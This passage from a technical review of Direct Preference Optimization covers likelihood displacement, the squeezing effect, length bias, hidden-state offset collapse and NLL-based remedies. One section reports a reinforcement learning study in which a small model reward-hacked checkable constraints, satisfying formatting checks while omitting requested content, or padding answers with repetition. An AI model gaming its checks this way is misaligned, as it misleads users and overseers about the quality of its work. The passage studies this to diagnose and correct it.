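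They tested the score on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each model, they trained separately on subsets of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest score. On UltraFeedback, the order of the subsets by score exactly matched their order by change in likelihood. Pairs with high scores produced severe displacement, while pairs with low scores raised the likelihood of the chosen responses. The same model, loss and dataset can therefore raise or lower that likelihood, depending on which pairs the developer selects. Earlier work had linked displacement to edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, but edit distance did not predict displacement in this test.

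The raw score depends on length. Nearly all inner products between hidden states are positive in current models, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. For the safety data, the researchers therefore used a length-normalised version and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses also prevented the refusal rate from dropping, but filtering raised it more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but with more than that, refusals dropped again.

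Discarding at least 85% of a dataset may waste useful pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs of similar responses can provide useful local information even when a margin-based loss handles them badly. It uses them as comparisons to help infer a training direction, instead of fitting the margin to them directly. The refusal experiment doesn't show how much information was lost, because a model whose only task is to refuse can learn little from a pair of refusals.

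### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland found that displacement can also arise from the rejected response alone. During their DPO runs, every response they tracked lost likelihood, including ones that only resembled the chosen or the rejected response. The lost probability went to whatever output was already most likely under the model.

The cause is the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. A gradient step that pushes down one output lowers its score and raises the score of each other output in proportion to its own current probability. If four outputs have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step of size 1 pushes down the last, the new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most probable output gains 0.10, nearly all of it from the two in the middle, because the penalised output started at only 0.01. If the chosen response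 is one of those two, it loses likelihood even if it doesn't resemble the rejected response at all.

DPO also pushes the chosen response up. When both responses continue the same context, the upward and downward pushes cancel in the scores of all other tokens. This is why separate scores for each response gave nearly the intended policy in the example with responses A to D. Once the responses diverge, their contexts differ, so the pushes cancel only partly. Ren and Sutherland prove the effect for simple classifiers and warn that it is more complicated in a language model.

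The effect is strongest when the rejected response is already improbable. Responses written by people or by other models are often improbable under the policy, so Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing from on-policy samples, which the model itself generated. A toy experiment by Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, supports this. They trained a small network on four prompts with ten possible responses. The chosen responses gained probability early in training and lost it later, while responses that were not in any pair gained probability. The problem was less pronounced when the trained responses started with a higher probability, a setup meant to imitate on-policy data. However, on-policy sampling does not always prevent the problem, since the refusal pairs that damaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct were its own samples.

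In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) reproduced the squeezing effect by training Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from the HH dialogue dataset for five to six epochs, a fairly long run. Chosen responses lost 11.90 nats and rejected ones 26.35, while the model's most probable outputs gained 5.85. Mouiche and Bahi also tried Ren and Sutherland's proposed remedy of fine-tuning on both chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones start out less improbable. It did not help the chosen responses, which lost 12.20 nats.

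Weakening the push on a rejected response once it had become improbable did help. The researchers multiplied the response's log-ratio by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as its probability falls. The chosen responses then gained 1.17 to 1.30 nats, and unrelated responses lost far less than before. This is good evidence that the continued push on improbable responses caused the fall. However, the factor also slows the growth of the log-probability margin, which keeps the push on the chosen response strong for longer. The margin grew by 8.5 to 8.9 nats, compared with 14.45 under ordinary DPO.

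*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to rejected-response updates that grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves sharply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that take images as well as text. It attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. The loss on these pairs is small and DPO reduces their weight, but often not by enough to suppress the updates on the rejected responses.

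### When a fall is harmless

DPO has improved many models while lowering the likelihood of their chosen responses. Razin and colleagues conclude that this displacement may often be benign in general instruction following and need no correction there. A request for travel advice, for example, has many good answers, and shifting probability from one to another does not make the model worse.

Im and colleagues argue that DPO can improve output while making chosen responses less likely because the fall in likelihood is concentrated in a few outlier tokens. Tokens with very low probabilities dominate the gradient, which may be why the large shifts are so concentrated. But a concentrated fall is not always safe, because a single token, such as "No" or "Yes", can decide what an answer means.

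Whether a fall in likelihood matters also depends on where the chosen responses came from. Yuan and colleagues consider it most worrying when the chosen response is close to ideal, such as a human solution to a mathematics problem or the output of a much stronger model. If both responses are samples from a model still in training, it is unclear whether even the chosen one should become more likely. They see the opposite danger in safety training, where a rise in both likelihoods makes the unsafe response more likely even though the margin improves.

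Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACPO* that displacement causes hallucinations in models that describe images. Chosen and rejected descriptions often name the same objects correctly, so penalising the rejected description also lowers the probability of those correct words. Their method reduces the penalty once the margin reaches a target. In InternVL3 models, it stopped the decline in the likelihood of chosen responses and generally did better than other methods on hallucination benchmarks. But it also adjusts the target for length, so the benchmark gains cannot be credited to the likelihood of chosen responses alone.

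Keeping the likelihood of preferred responses steady does not prevent every harmful effect of training. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an added SFT loss kept the implicit reward of chosen responses between −0.072 and +0.052 while the implicit reward of rejected responses fell to −14.2, but the model still lost ability on tasks that the training did not target. The paper also cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed standard DPO after correction for multiple tests.

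## Experiments on whether higher likelihood means better responses

Under likelihood inflation, the policy that most increases the likelihood of the chosen responses often won't write the best answers, so likelihood is an unreliable measure of quality. To demonstrate inflation in a DPO run, an experiment must show that the chosen responses gain likelihood, that other text in the same context gains it too, and that the model's own answers don't improve. The main experiments on this question each measured only some of these changes, and one used reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

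### Likelihood and win probability

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two instruction-tuned models from Cohere, the 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions of Command R, on two preference datasets. UltraFeedback provided 62,600 training pairs, and BinarizedPref, a private dataset, provided more than 100,000, covering conversation in several languages, code, tool use and safety.

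They trained policies with three losses (DPO, IPO and a hinge loss from an earlier method, SLiC), using six settings for each to get different likelihoods. The hinge loss drops to zero once the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by 1. In further runs they added an NLL term with four weights. No run lasted longer than one pass through the data.

They measured likelihood as the average log-probability per token of chosen responses in a held-out set. To measure quality, they had each policy answer 433 prompts and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and four other models. They then used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each difference in reward into a probability of winning.

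The best policies tended to have mid-range likelihoods. A quadratic curve predicted win probability from likelihood better than a straight line, with a typical error about 24% lower for the 7B model and 26% lower for the 35B model. An extra coefficient always improves a fit a little, but this one removed over 40% of the variance the line left unexplained. A wide gap between chosen and rejected likelihoods did not guarantee good answers. DPO and IPO runs with very large gaps lost win probability after about 1,000 steps, similar to the over-optimisation Rafailov and colleagues found for DPO, IPO and SLiC at three model sizes.

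So in DPO, the likelihood of the chosen responses is a poor guide to quality. This is weaker evidence for inflation, because the chosen responses became less likely as the DPO and IPO runs went on. The policies that gave them the highest likelihood had therefore probably changed least from the starting model, and may have lost comparisons because they had learned little rather than because their likelihood was too high.

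The runs with an NLL term provide some evidence, because the term raises likelihood in a different way. Win probability barely changed when the term had little effect on likelihood. Runs with similar likelihoods also had similar win probability and diversity throughout training, whatever the term's weight. Responses could still get worse when the term did raise likelihood.

Answer length does not seem to explain the pattern. Its correlation with the likelihood of chosen responses was −0.11 for the 7B model and 0.20 for the 35B model, and neither was statistically significant. But a linear correlation can miss a curved relation, and this test does not show whether the reward model gave longer answers higher scores.

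Shi and colleagues think moderate likelihood helps because it allows more diverse responses. Within each method, policies with a lower chosen likelihood used a wider range of word sequences across prompts. Early in training, win probability rose along with this diversity, but too much diversity lowered it. The experiments did not vary diversity independently of likelihood, so diversity could be a side effect and not the cause of the improvement.

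On two sets of trivia questions testing factual recall, by contrast, policies with a higher chosen likelihood scored better. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer. When asked where Dakar is, a high-likelihood policy answered "Senegal" and scored 100%, while one with a middling likelihood gave a correct full sentence and scored 8.7%. But the trend was similar when GPT-4o judged whether the 7B model's answers were correct on one of the two sets. High likelihood may therefore be worth keeping for questions with one right answer, even if it makes open-ended writing somewhat worse.

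### Signs that likelihood has fallen too far

If a modest fall in the chosen likelihood does no harm but a large one does, a developer needs to know when to stop training. Shi and colleagues propose two signs, both based on the model's ten most probable tokens at each position.

One is the entropy over these ten tokens, which is high when the probability is spread evenly among them and low when one token has most of it. In DPO and IPO runs, entropy first rose and then fell, often changing direction at about the same time as win probability.

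A position with only two plausible tokens shows why entropy can rise and then fall as the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose the chosen response's token starts with a probability of 0.9 and the alternative with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. As training lowers the first token's probability to 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit and the model's output becomes more varied. If that probability keeps falling to 0.1, the entropy returns to 0.47 bits, but the model now gives a probability of 0.9 to the alternative, which no judge chose.

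The other sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. It appeared in the hinge-loss runs on UltraFeedback, where entropy kept rising while answers got worse. When this total falls, the model picks unlikely tokens more often, which can make it switch languages mid-answer. On BinarizedPref, the total did not fall for either model size.

Both signs concern displacement. Under inflation, if the probability of the chosen token in the example rose from 0.9 to 0.99, entropy would fall straight away, to 0.08 bits. Entropy can therefore fall with either problem, and only the likelihood of the chosen responses distinguishes them. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training once entropy drops below a threshold, but they found the signs by looking back over finished runs, so a threshold would still need testing on new ones.

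### Rewarding likelihood directly

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran a reinforcement learning experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, that rewarded likelihood on its own, which DPO never does.

Their prompts combined a request with constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Models trained only on the results of these checks learned to satisfy the constraints and neglect the request. One prompt was to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, using "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model put "!?!?" before each term but gave no definitions.

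Such answers are improbable as replies to the request, so the researchers tried adding a bonus for likelihood:

reward = v + 0.1 · exp(ℓ), whenever v is above zero

Here v is the share of constraints that the response satisfies, and ℓ is the response's average log-probability per token under the frozen starting model, which sees the request without the constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

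| Training reward | Average log-likelihood | Quality | Length in tokens | Constraint satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −1.50 | 3.98 | 485 | 22.2% |
| Constraints only | −5.91 | 2.16 | 152 | 41.4% |
| Constraints and likelihood | −0.68 | 1.91 | 1,677 | 36.8% |
| Constraints and a bonus inside a likelihood range | −1.42 | 4.01 | 550 | 28.8% |

With the likelihood bonus, the typical (geometric mean) token probability rose from about 22% to 51%, while quality fell by more than half. The answers became long and repetitive. The share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% in the starting model's answers to 18% after training with the bonus.

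Repetition raises a response's average log-probability because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared a few times. Suppose a response has 200 ordinary tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5. If the model then adds 800 tokens of repetition at −0.1 each, the average for the whole response rises to −0.38, although the reader gains nothing from the added text.

The last row of the table shows the method Yoon and colleagues propose instead. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them, and the likelihoods of these two answers set a lower and an upper limit. A response between the limits gets a fixed bonus if it satisfies at least one constraint. A response above the upper limit gets nothing, even if it satisfies every constraint. Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51 and answers grew to 780 tokens. Without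 the lower limit, quality was 2.16, no better than with constraints alone.

The experiment shows that a response can be highly probable under a language model and still be bad, and that a policy optimising likelihood directly can find such responses. It does not show that DPO would find them. The bonus used likelihood under a frozen model, whereas DPO's implicit reward counts only the change in likelihood since training began. DPO would also subtract the score of a rejected response, which repetition might raise too. Most importantly, the reinforcement learning policy kept writing new responses and learned from the ones that scored well. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it cannot discover in this way that repetition raises the score.

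The nearest counterpart in DPO is the overlong summaries that wide beam search produced. Lamparth and colleagues point out that wide beam search also produced them with PPO, so even that failure is not specific to DPO.

### Learning random labels

The DPO loss can also fall when the labels contain no preference to learn. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, took pairs from the HH dialogue dataset and decided by coin flip which response in each pair to label as chosen. They then trained two models on these labels for three epochs, both starting from the same fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B. One was an ordinary DPO policy, and the other was an explicit reward model, which replaces the next-token prediction layer with one that outputs a single score.

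The explicit reward model's training loss stayed near ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss expected from guessing, while DPO's fell close to zero. On held-out pairs with their original labels, the explicit model's loss again stayed near the guessing level, while DPO's rose substantially. The results were consistent across the β values tested, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.2 for DPO and up to 1 for the explicit model.

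This experiment measured DPO directly, and it shows that large margins on the training pairs need not reflect any preference. Because the researchers tracked losses and not the likelihood of each response, we don't know how the policy produced those margins. The chosen responses may have become more or less likely.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the output layers. The explicit reward model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters, while DPO's has about 103 million. DPO's implicit reward also sums a log-ratio for every token, so the policy has many ways to memorise an arbitrary label. They conclude that, with the same model size and training settings, the implicit reward is more flexible and more prone to memorisation.

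Equal settings may simply let DPO learn faster, because the same small change in the network can move a sum over hundreds of tokens much further than it moves a single score. With a longer run or a higher learning rate, the explicit model might also have memorised the labels.

The test also used harsher settings than normal training. Its learning rate was ten times that of the researchers' main DPO experiments, which lasted only one epoch. In those main experiments, they trained Pythia-2.8B with some labels flipped. With the original simulated labels, a separate reward model scored the DPO policy's answers higher than the reference model's on 79% of test prompts. With 30% of the labels flipped, the figure was 66%, and with 45% flipped it was 52%. Nearly uninformative labels thus left the policy about as good as it was before training. DPO can memorise noise, but how much it does so in practice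 depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs.

### Longer answers

Real labels often favour features other than quality. Length is the best-documented example in DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, the preferred responses were on average only about 5% longer than the rejected ones in the HH dataset, and 8% longer in the Reddit summaries. Yet after DPO, Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long on average, far outside the usual range of the training data. A smaller β made them longer still.

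In a run on HH, most of the growth in answer length came early, with answers nearly doubling in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. Length and the KL divergence from the reference model kept rising for the rest of the two epochs, but quality did not improve further.

The remedy in that paper subtracts a fixed amount of reward, α, for every token. In the DPO loss, this adds α times the chosen response's length minus the rejected response's length to the margin. If α is 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.50 when the chosen response is 50 tokens longer, and 0.62 when it is 50 tokens shorter. A policy trained this way on HH kept improving throughout training and ended with a higher win rate than standard DPO, with responses almost half as long. This result is more convincing because GPT-4 is biased towards longer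 text.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) found in *BA-DPO* that DPO still lengthens answers in newer models. In their experiments with MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 human annotators, DPO raised the average answer length from 289 to 385 tokens in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and from 310 to 378 in one with 8 billion.

Their analysis also helps explain how a slight bias can have a large effect. If annotators add a bonus c to the reward of any response with some feature, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of such a response over the same response without the feature by e^(c/β). A bonus of 0.1 shifts annotators from an even choice to only a 52.5% preference, but with β at 0.1 it multiplies the policy's odds by 2.7. This follows from the KL-penalised objective itself, so RLHF with an equally biased reward model has the same problem.

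The imbalance between long and short responses in DPO's sum over tokens may also lengthen answers, but the evidence is mixed. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* introduces SamPO, which removes the imbalance by scoring an equal number of randomly sampled tokens from each response, and reports much less verbosity than with DPO. When Ferrara and colleagues trained on MultiPref, however, SamPO's answers were slightly longer than DPO's at 8 billion parameters and clearly longer at 0.5 billion (421 tokens against 385). The sum does not seem to be the main cause of longer answers, at least in that dataset.

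Another of their results suggests the opposite. The annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, yet DPO hardly changed how often the models used it. Bias in the labels alone would not obviously explain that difference. *Limite 1B* averages over tokens instead of summing, and sets β to 5. For a 200-token response, that is equivalent to a β of 0.025 on the sum.

Length also makes it harder to tell whether DPO has improved a model. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiments at 8 billion parameters, the reward model ranked the training methods in order of answer length. Its score rose from 4.9 for the reference model to 6.5 for DPO, but some of that gain may come from length. They therefore also checked how well each policy's implicit reward predicted the annotators' choices. Standard DPO predicted them better when the two responses differed clearly in length, a sign that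 it had learned the length bias. With the per-token penalty at α = 0.005, the pattern reversed, which they interpret as a new bias towards short answers. At α = 0.02, the smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens and its use of Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% under standard DPO.

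## A shared shift in hidden states that ranking losses barely register

When two responses gain or lose likelihood together, the cause is usually a change inside the network that affects both. *ECHO* traces one such change to the model's hidden states. In its most extreme runs, models ranked held-out responses almost perfectly but repeated a single word fragment when generating text. The chosen responses usually lost likelihood in these runs, and the token that gained likelihood was unrelated to them, so this is mostly a form of displacement. Most of the runs also used a loss other than DPO.

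### One vector for every position

Razin and colleagues explained displacement by the hidden states and unembeddings of the particular responses in a pair. The output layer computes each token's score, or logit, as the inner product of the hidden state and that token's unembedding. *ECHO* instead concerns a shift shared by the hidden states of nearly all responses.

The researchers ran a trained model and its base model over the same rejected responses and compared the final hidden states at every position. The average difference, over positions and responses, is the *common-mode offset* b. The rest of the difference at position t is a residual, r_t:

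h_t (trained) = h_t (base) + b + r_t

The equation holds by definition, because any two models have an average difference. The researchers found that individual responses stay close to that average. They computed a separate offset for each of 900 rejected responses, and the median cosine with the overall offset was above 0.97 in all six runs they measured. The cosines between the offsets of chosen and rejected responses ranged from 0.83 to 0.996.

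Adding b to a hidden state changes each token's logit by the inner product of b and that token's unembedding vector. This amount is the same in every context, so b works like a fixed bonus or penalty for each token.

Suppose that the base model is nearly certain of the next token at every position, and that the logit of some rare token is 20 lower. Adding 10 to the rare token's logit has no visible effect, because its probability is still about 0.005%. Adding 25 instead puts it 5 ahead, which gives it a probability of 99.3% and lowers the log-probability of every other token by 5 nats. The chosen and rejected responses then both lose 5 nats per token, and the difference between their average log-probabilities stays the same.

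### Accurate rankings and broken text

The main experiment used a listwise loss. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extended pairwise comparison to ranked lists of any length, and *ECHO* uses the ranking part of that method. With four responses, the loss favours the best over the other three, then the second over the remaining two, then the third over the last. A response's score is its average log-probability per token, with no reference model. With two responses, the loss is the same as SimPO's loss without the target margin.

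The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of driving decisions, ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. After 504 steps, or three passes through the data, the model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of the texts it generated were degenerate, and nearly all of those repeated the fragment "textt". On rejected responses, 89% of the probability that training took from other tokens went to "textt". The chosen responses lost about 11 nats of log-probability per token.

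The same training on other base models, with up to six times as many steps, led to collapse in 14 of 17 model lineages. A run counted as collapsed if one token received most of the released probability or if most samples degenerated. Twelve of the collapsed lineages ended on a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". In Gemma-2-9B the chosen responses gained a little likelihood, so collapse does not require displacement. Of the three models that did not collapse, only Llama-3.2-3B was trained for the full six times as many steps.

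Most of these runs trained small adapters added to the model, but updating all of Llama-2's parameters also led to collapse. The researchers had used two earlier runs to predict that this collapse would happen between steps 200 and 300, and it happened at step 250.

The tokens that took over were often rare in the model's training data. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary separately from that data, so some tokens rarely or never occur in training. Land and Bartolo (2024) found in *Fishing for Magikarp* that such under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. Many of the tokens in the collapsed driving runs had unusually long unembeddings, so the same offset gave them a larger bonus. Ordinary tokens can also take over, as when Llama-2 collapsed onto the fragment "Conf" on UltraFeedback.

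The base models typically gave the eventual winning token a log-probability 17 to 39 nats below that of their most likely token. The squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described shifts probability toward outputs that are already likely, so it does not explain these collapses.

### Tens of nats in the scores, a few in the margin

To measure how much this shift affects the loss, the researchers added only the trained offset to the base model's hidden states and scored held-out responses again. In four collapsing runs, the offset lowered the scores of both chosen and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token. It changed the margin between their average log-probabilities by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats in a typical list. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a ranking loss, so the loss did little to limit the offset.

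The offset is not the only cause of the change in likelihood. In the driving run, the offset alone would have lowered the log-likelihood of the chosen responses by 65 nats per token, but training lowered it by only 21 on the same lists. The position-specific residuals accounted for much of the difference.

### Adding, hiding and removing the offset

A vector that accompanies a collapse need not cause it, so the researchers intervened in four ways.

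Adding only the offset b to the base model's hidden states made the collapse token the most probable at nearly every position in the rejected responses, while adding only the residuals rarely did.

The researchers then injected the offset into a base model with no preference training. The collapse token dominated the model's output on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect, which makes this the most convincing of the tests. When they removed the part of the offset that pointed at the collapse token, the model collapsed onto a different token.

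In the third test, the researchers subtracted the offset b from the hidden states before scoring the rejected responses during training, so the model could no longer lower those scores by letting the offset grow. In the main Llama-2 setting, the offset kept most of its length but turned away from the vocabulary, and no token came to dominate. This test is harder to interpret because the chosen scores still included the offset. Any harm to them no longer cancelled out of the margin, so it could affect the loss.

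Finally, the researchers subtracted half of the offset's effect on the logits in a model that had already collapsed. This reduced the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 held-out prompts, and the chosen responses regained 8.7 nats per token of log-probability. Lowering only the logit of "textt" left 22% of outputs degenerate, because a rare Cyrillic token replaced it. The repaired model wrote normal text but had never learned the answer format in the training data and did not use it.

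Collapse also depends on the size of the bonus the offset gives a token. No token took over when the researchers injected a quarter of the offset, but one did when they injected half. Across 510 snapshots from ten collapsing lineages and three healthy runs, the collapse token ranked first at more than half of positions only once its typical bonus exceeded the gap by which the base model preferred its own top token. Exceeding that gap did not guarantee collapse. In Llama-3.2-3B, the bonus for the subword "e" reached 2.75 times the gap, yet "e" ranked first at only 29% of positions and the text stayed fluent.

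### Shared shifts in ordinary fine-tuning

A shared shift does not require a ranking loss. Training Llama-2 only to reproduce the chosen driving responses shifted the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99). But this shift raised no token's logit by more than 3.4, and no collapse followed.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a similar shift in the activations of models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. The shift appeared even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, and adding the average shift during generation produced text that resembled the training data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect, which the paper suggests may be a form of overfitting.

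Standard DPO also moves hidden states in a common direction. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and measured how the final hidden state changed on held-out prompts. The changes had cosine similarities in the high 0.9s with their average. Subtracting an averaged preference direction from the trained model's hidden states nearly restored its pre-DPO behaviour. Here the shared shift carried much of what DPO was meant to teach, so a shared shift alone does not indicate damage.

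### Which losses lead to collapse

*ECHO* compares several losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Each run in the table starts from the Llama-2-7B base model. A reward model judged how often each run's answers beat the base model's.

| Loss | Training length | Demand (nats per token) | Released probability on one token | Degenerate samples | Wins over base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 97% | 99% | 25% |
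| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 86% | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 3× | 2.4 | 27% | 80% | 7% |
| Standard DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 4% | 3% | 68% |
| Standard DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 4% | 1% | 66% |

Standard DPO developed an offset but did not collapse, even with three times the training. The offset was about a sixth as long as the per-token run's after normal training, and about half as long after extended training. It had little effect on likelihood. After normal training, it lowered chosen and rejected scores by only 0.005 and 0.013 nats per token, both smaller than the typical change in the margin. DPO therefore does not show the extreme imbalance between scores and margin seen in the collapsing runs.

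Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse, so the reference model is not what protects DPO. The researchers point to a loss's *demand*, their term for the margin per token at which the loss almost stops widening the margin further. The weight on a pair falls to about 1% of its initial value when β times the margin reaches 5. With β at 0.12, the per-token loss reaches that point at a margin of 42 nats per token. DPO sums over the response, which averages 182 tokens here, so with β at 0.1 it reaches that point at only about 0.3 nats per token.

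Demand is probably not the full explanation. The researchers also ran DPO with β as low as 0.0003, which raises its demand to about 92 nats per token, but only the per-token losses passed the threshold for collapse. The low-β runs may have ended before their margins grew that large.

In SimPO's normal run, the samples turned into strings of unrelated words without any token taking over, so a check for repetition does not catch the deterioration. This collapse came only after nine passes through the pairs with all parameters in training. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B trained with SimPO's official settings did not collapse even after nine passes. After three passes, two reward models scored its answers higher than the starting model's on 63% and 65% of prompts, but after nine passes these figures were only 34% and 33%.

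This decline did not show up in ranking accuracy. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to win less often against the base model, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79 under the two reward models. The runs used different losses, so the correlation does not show that better ranking itself makes text worse.

The offset may give an earlier signal of collapse. In seven of nine lineages, the eventual collapse token was among the eight with the largest bonus before it took over, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. The researchers found this pattern in completed runs and have not used it to stop a run.

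### Why an NLL term was not enough

An NLL term depends on the absolute likelihood of the chosen response, so a shift that lowers all scores now changes the loss. The researchers added one with a weight of 1 to the driving runs. After three times the normal training, one rare token still held 71% of the released probability in Llama-2. Only 2% of the generated samples were degenerate, so the term stopped most of the visible repetition. However, it applies only to tokens in the chosen response, and the collapse could move to positions after the answer ends. Two other methods that restrain likelihood, DPO-Positive and the normalised loss of Im and colleagues, left 81% and 78% of the released probability on one token and produced more degenerate samples.

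The researchers prevented the collapse by combining the NLL term with a penalty on the offset and hiding the offset from the rejected scores. One version of the penalty limits the offset's length, and another limits the largest bonus it gives any token. They tested the combination on Llama-2, Mistral, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1, with up to three times the normal training. No token received more than 20% of the released probability, at most about 12% of samples were degenerate, and the models still ordered 94–96% of held-out pairs correctly.

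The penalties were less reliable with six times as much training. In the OLMo models, when a penalty kept probability from shifting to one kind of output, it often shifted to another, such as punctuation or an early end to the text. A further penalty on the residuals solved this in OLMo-3, but OLMo-2 began cycling through related words.

On UltraFeedback, controlling the offset helped little beyond the NLL term. Llama-2 beat the base model on 64% of prompts with the NLL term alone and on 65% with the full combination, close to standard DPO. Reducing the NLL weight from 1 to 0.1 in the combination lowered the win rate to 52%. With offset control but no NLL term, it was 17%.

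## Adding a negative log-likelihood term on the chosen response

A common remedy for likelihood displacement is to add a second loss that falls only when the chosen response becomes more probable. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods from the same period as DPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that combined a ranking loss with supervised training on a good response. SLiC-HF took that response from the supervised fine-tuning data or from the model's own top-ranked candidates, and RRHF used the candidate with the highest reward. DPO had no supervised term, and several groups soon added one.

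The added term works against displacement. It does nothing to discourage likelihood inflation and can make it worse.

### The combined loss

With a weight α on the new term, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(margin) − α log π(y_c|x)

The second term is the NLL of the chosen response, so policies with the same margin no longer have the same loss. The table shows scores for the policies from the four-response example, with β = 1 and α = 0.2.

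| | Reference | Intended | Inflated | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (chosen) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| NLL of A | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 3.91 |
| Combined loss | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 1.01 |

Of the three trained policies, the displaced one now has by far the highest loss. The inflated one has the lowest, although it gives the worst answers when C is the best response. The combined loss approaches its minimum of zero only as the model's probability of answering A approaches 1.

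At this weight, the displaced policy still has a lower loss than the reference model. Its loss would be higher only if α were above about 0.29.

The NLL term takes probability mainly from responses the model already favours. If each response has its own adjustable score, DPO leaves the scores of C and D unchanged, but the NLL term lowers the score of every response except A in proportion to its current probability. At the start, it therefore lowers the scores of C and D four times as fast as that of B, the response the judge rejected. When the margin reaches ln 4, A has a probability of about 0.23 and C and D have 0.36 each with the NLL term, compared with 0.19 and 0.38 under DPO alone. The difference is small at that point, but DPO's push fades as the margin grows, while the NLL term keeps pushing A's probability towards 1.

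In a real network, the term also affects the rejected response through shared parameters. Let w be the pair's weight, σ(−margin), and let g_c and g_r again be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The update now moves the parameters along

(βw + α) · g_c − βw · g_r

In the earlier made-up example, both responses lost likelihood, with squared gradient norms of 6 (chosen) and 14 (rejected) and an inner product of 8. With the added term, the chosen response gains likelihood when α exceeds βw/3, but the rejected response also gains likelihood when α exceeds 0.75βw. With β at 0.1 and the initial weight w at 1/2, these thresholds are about 0.017 and 0.038. The likelihoods move in the intended directions, chosen up and rejected down, only when α is between these two values.

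Both thresholds shrink as w does. If the gradients stay the same, an α of 0.02 lies between them at first but above both once the margin passes about 1, after which both responses gain likelihood. A fixed weight can thus turn displacement into inflation during a single run. An α of 0.2 would narrow the margin from the first step, because the NLL term here raises the rejected response's log-probability by 8 for every 6 it adds to the chosen one.

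### A penalty that switches off

Arka Pal and colleagues proposed a more selective remedy, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug* (2024). It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model:

loss = −log σ( margin − λ · max(0, −r_c) )

Here r_c is the implicit reward of the chosen response, and λ scales the penalty. When the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model, r_c is zero or more, so the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

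With λ at 1, the intended and inflated policies both keep their loss of 0.22. The displaced policy's loss rises to 0.81, above the reference model's 0.69. Unlike the NLL term, DPO-Positive therefore neither rewards nor discourages inflation.

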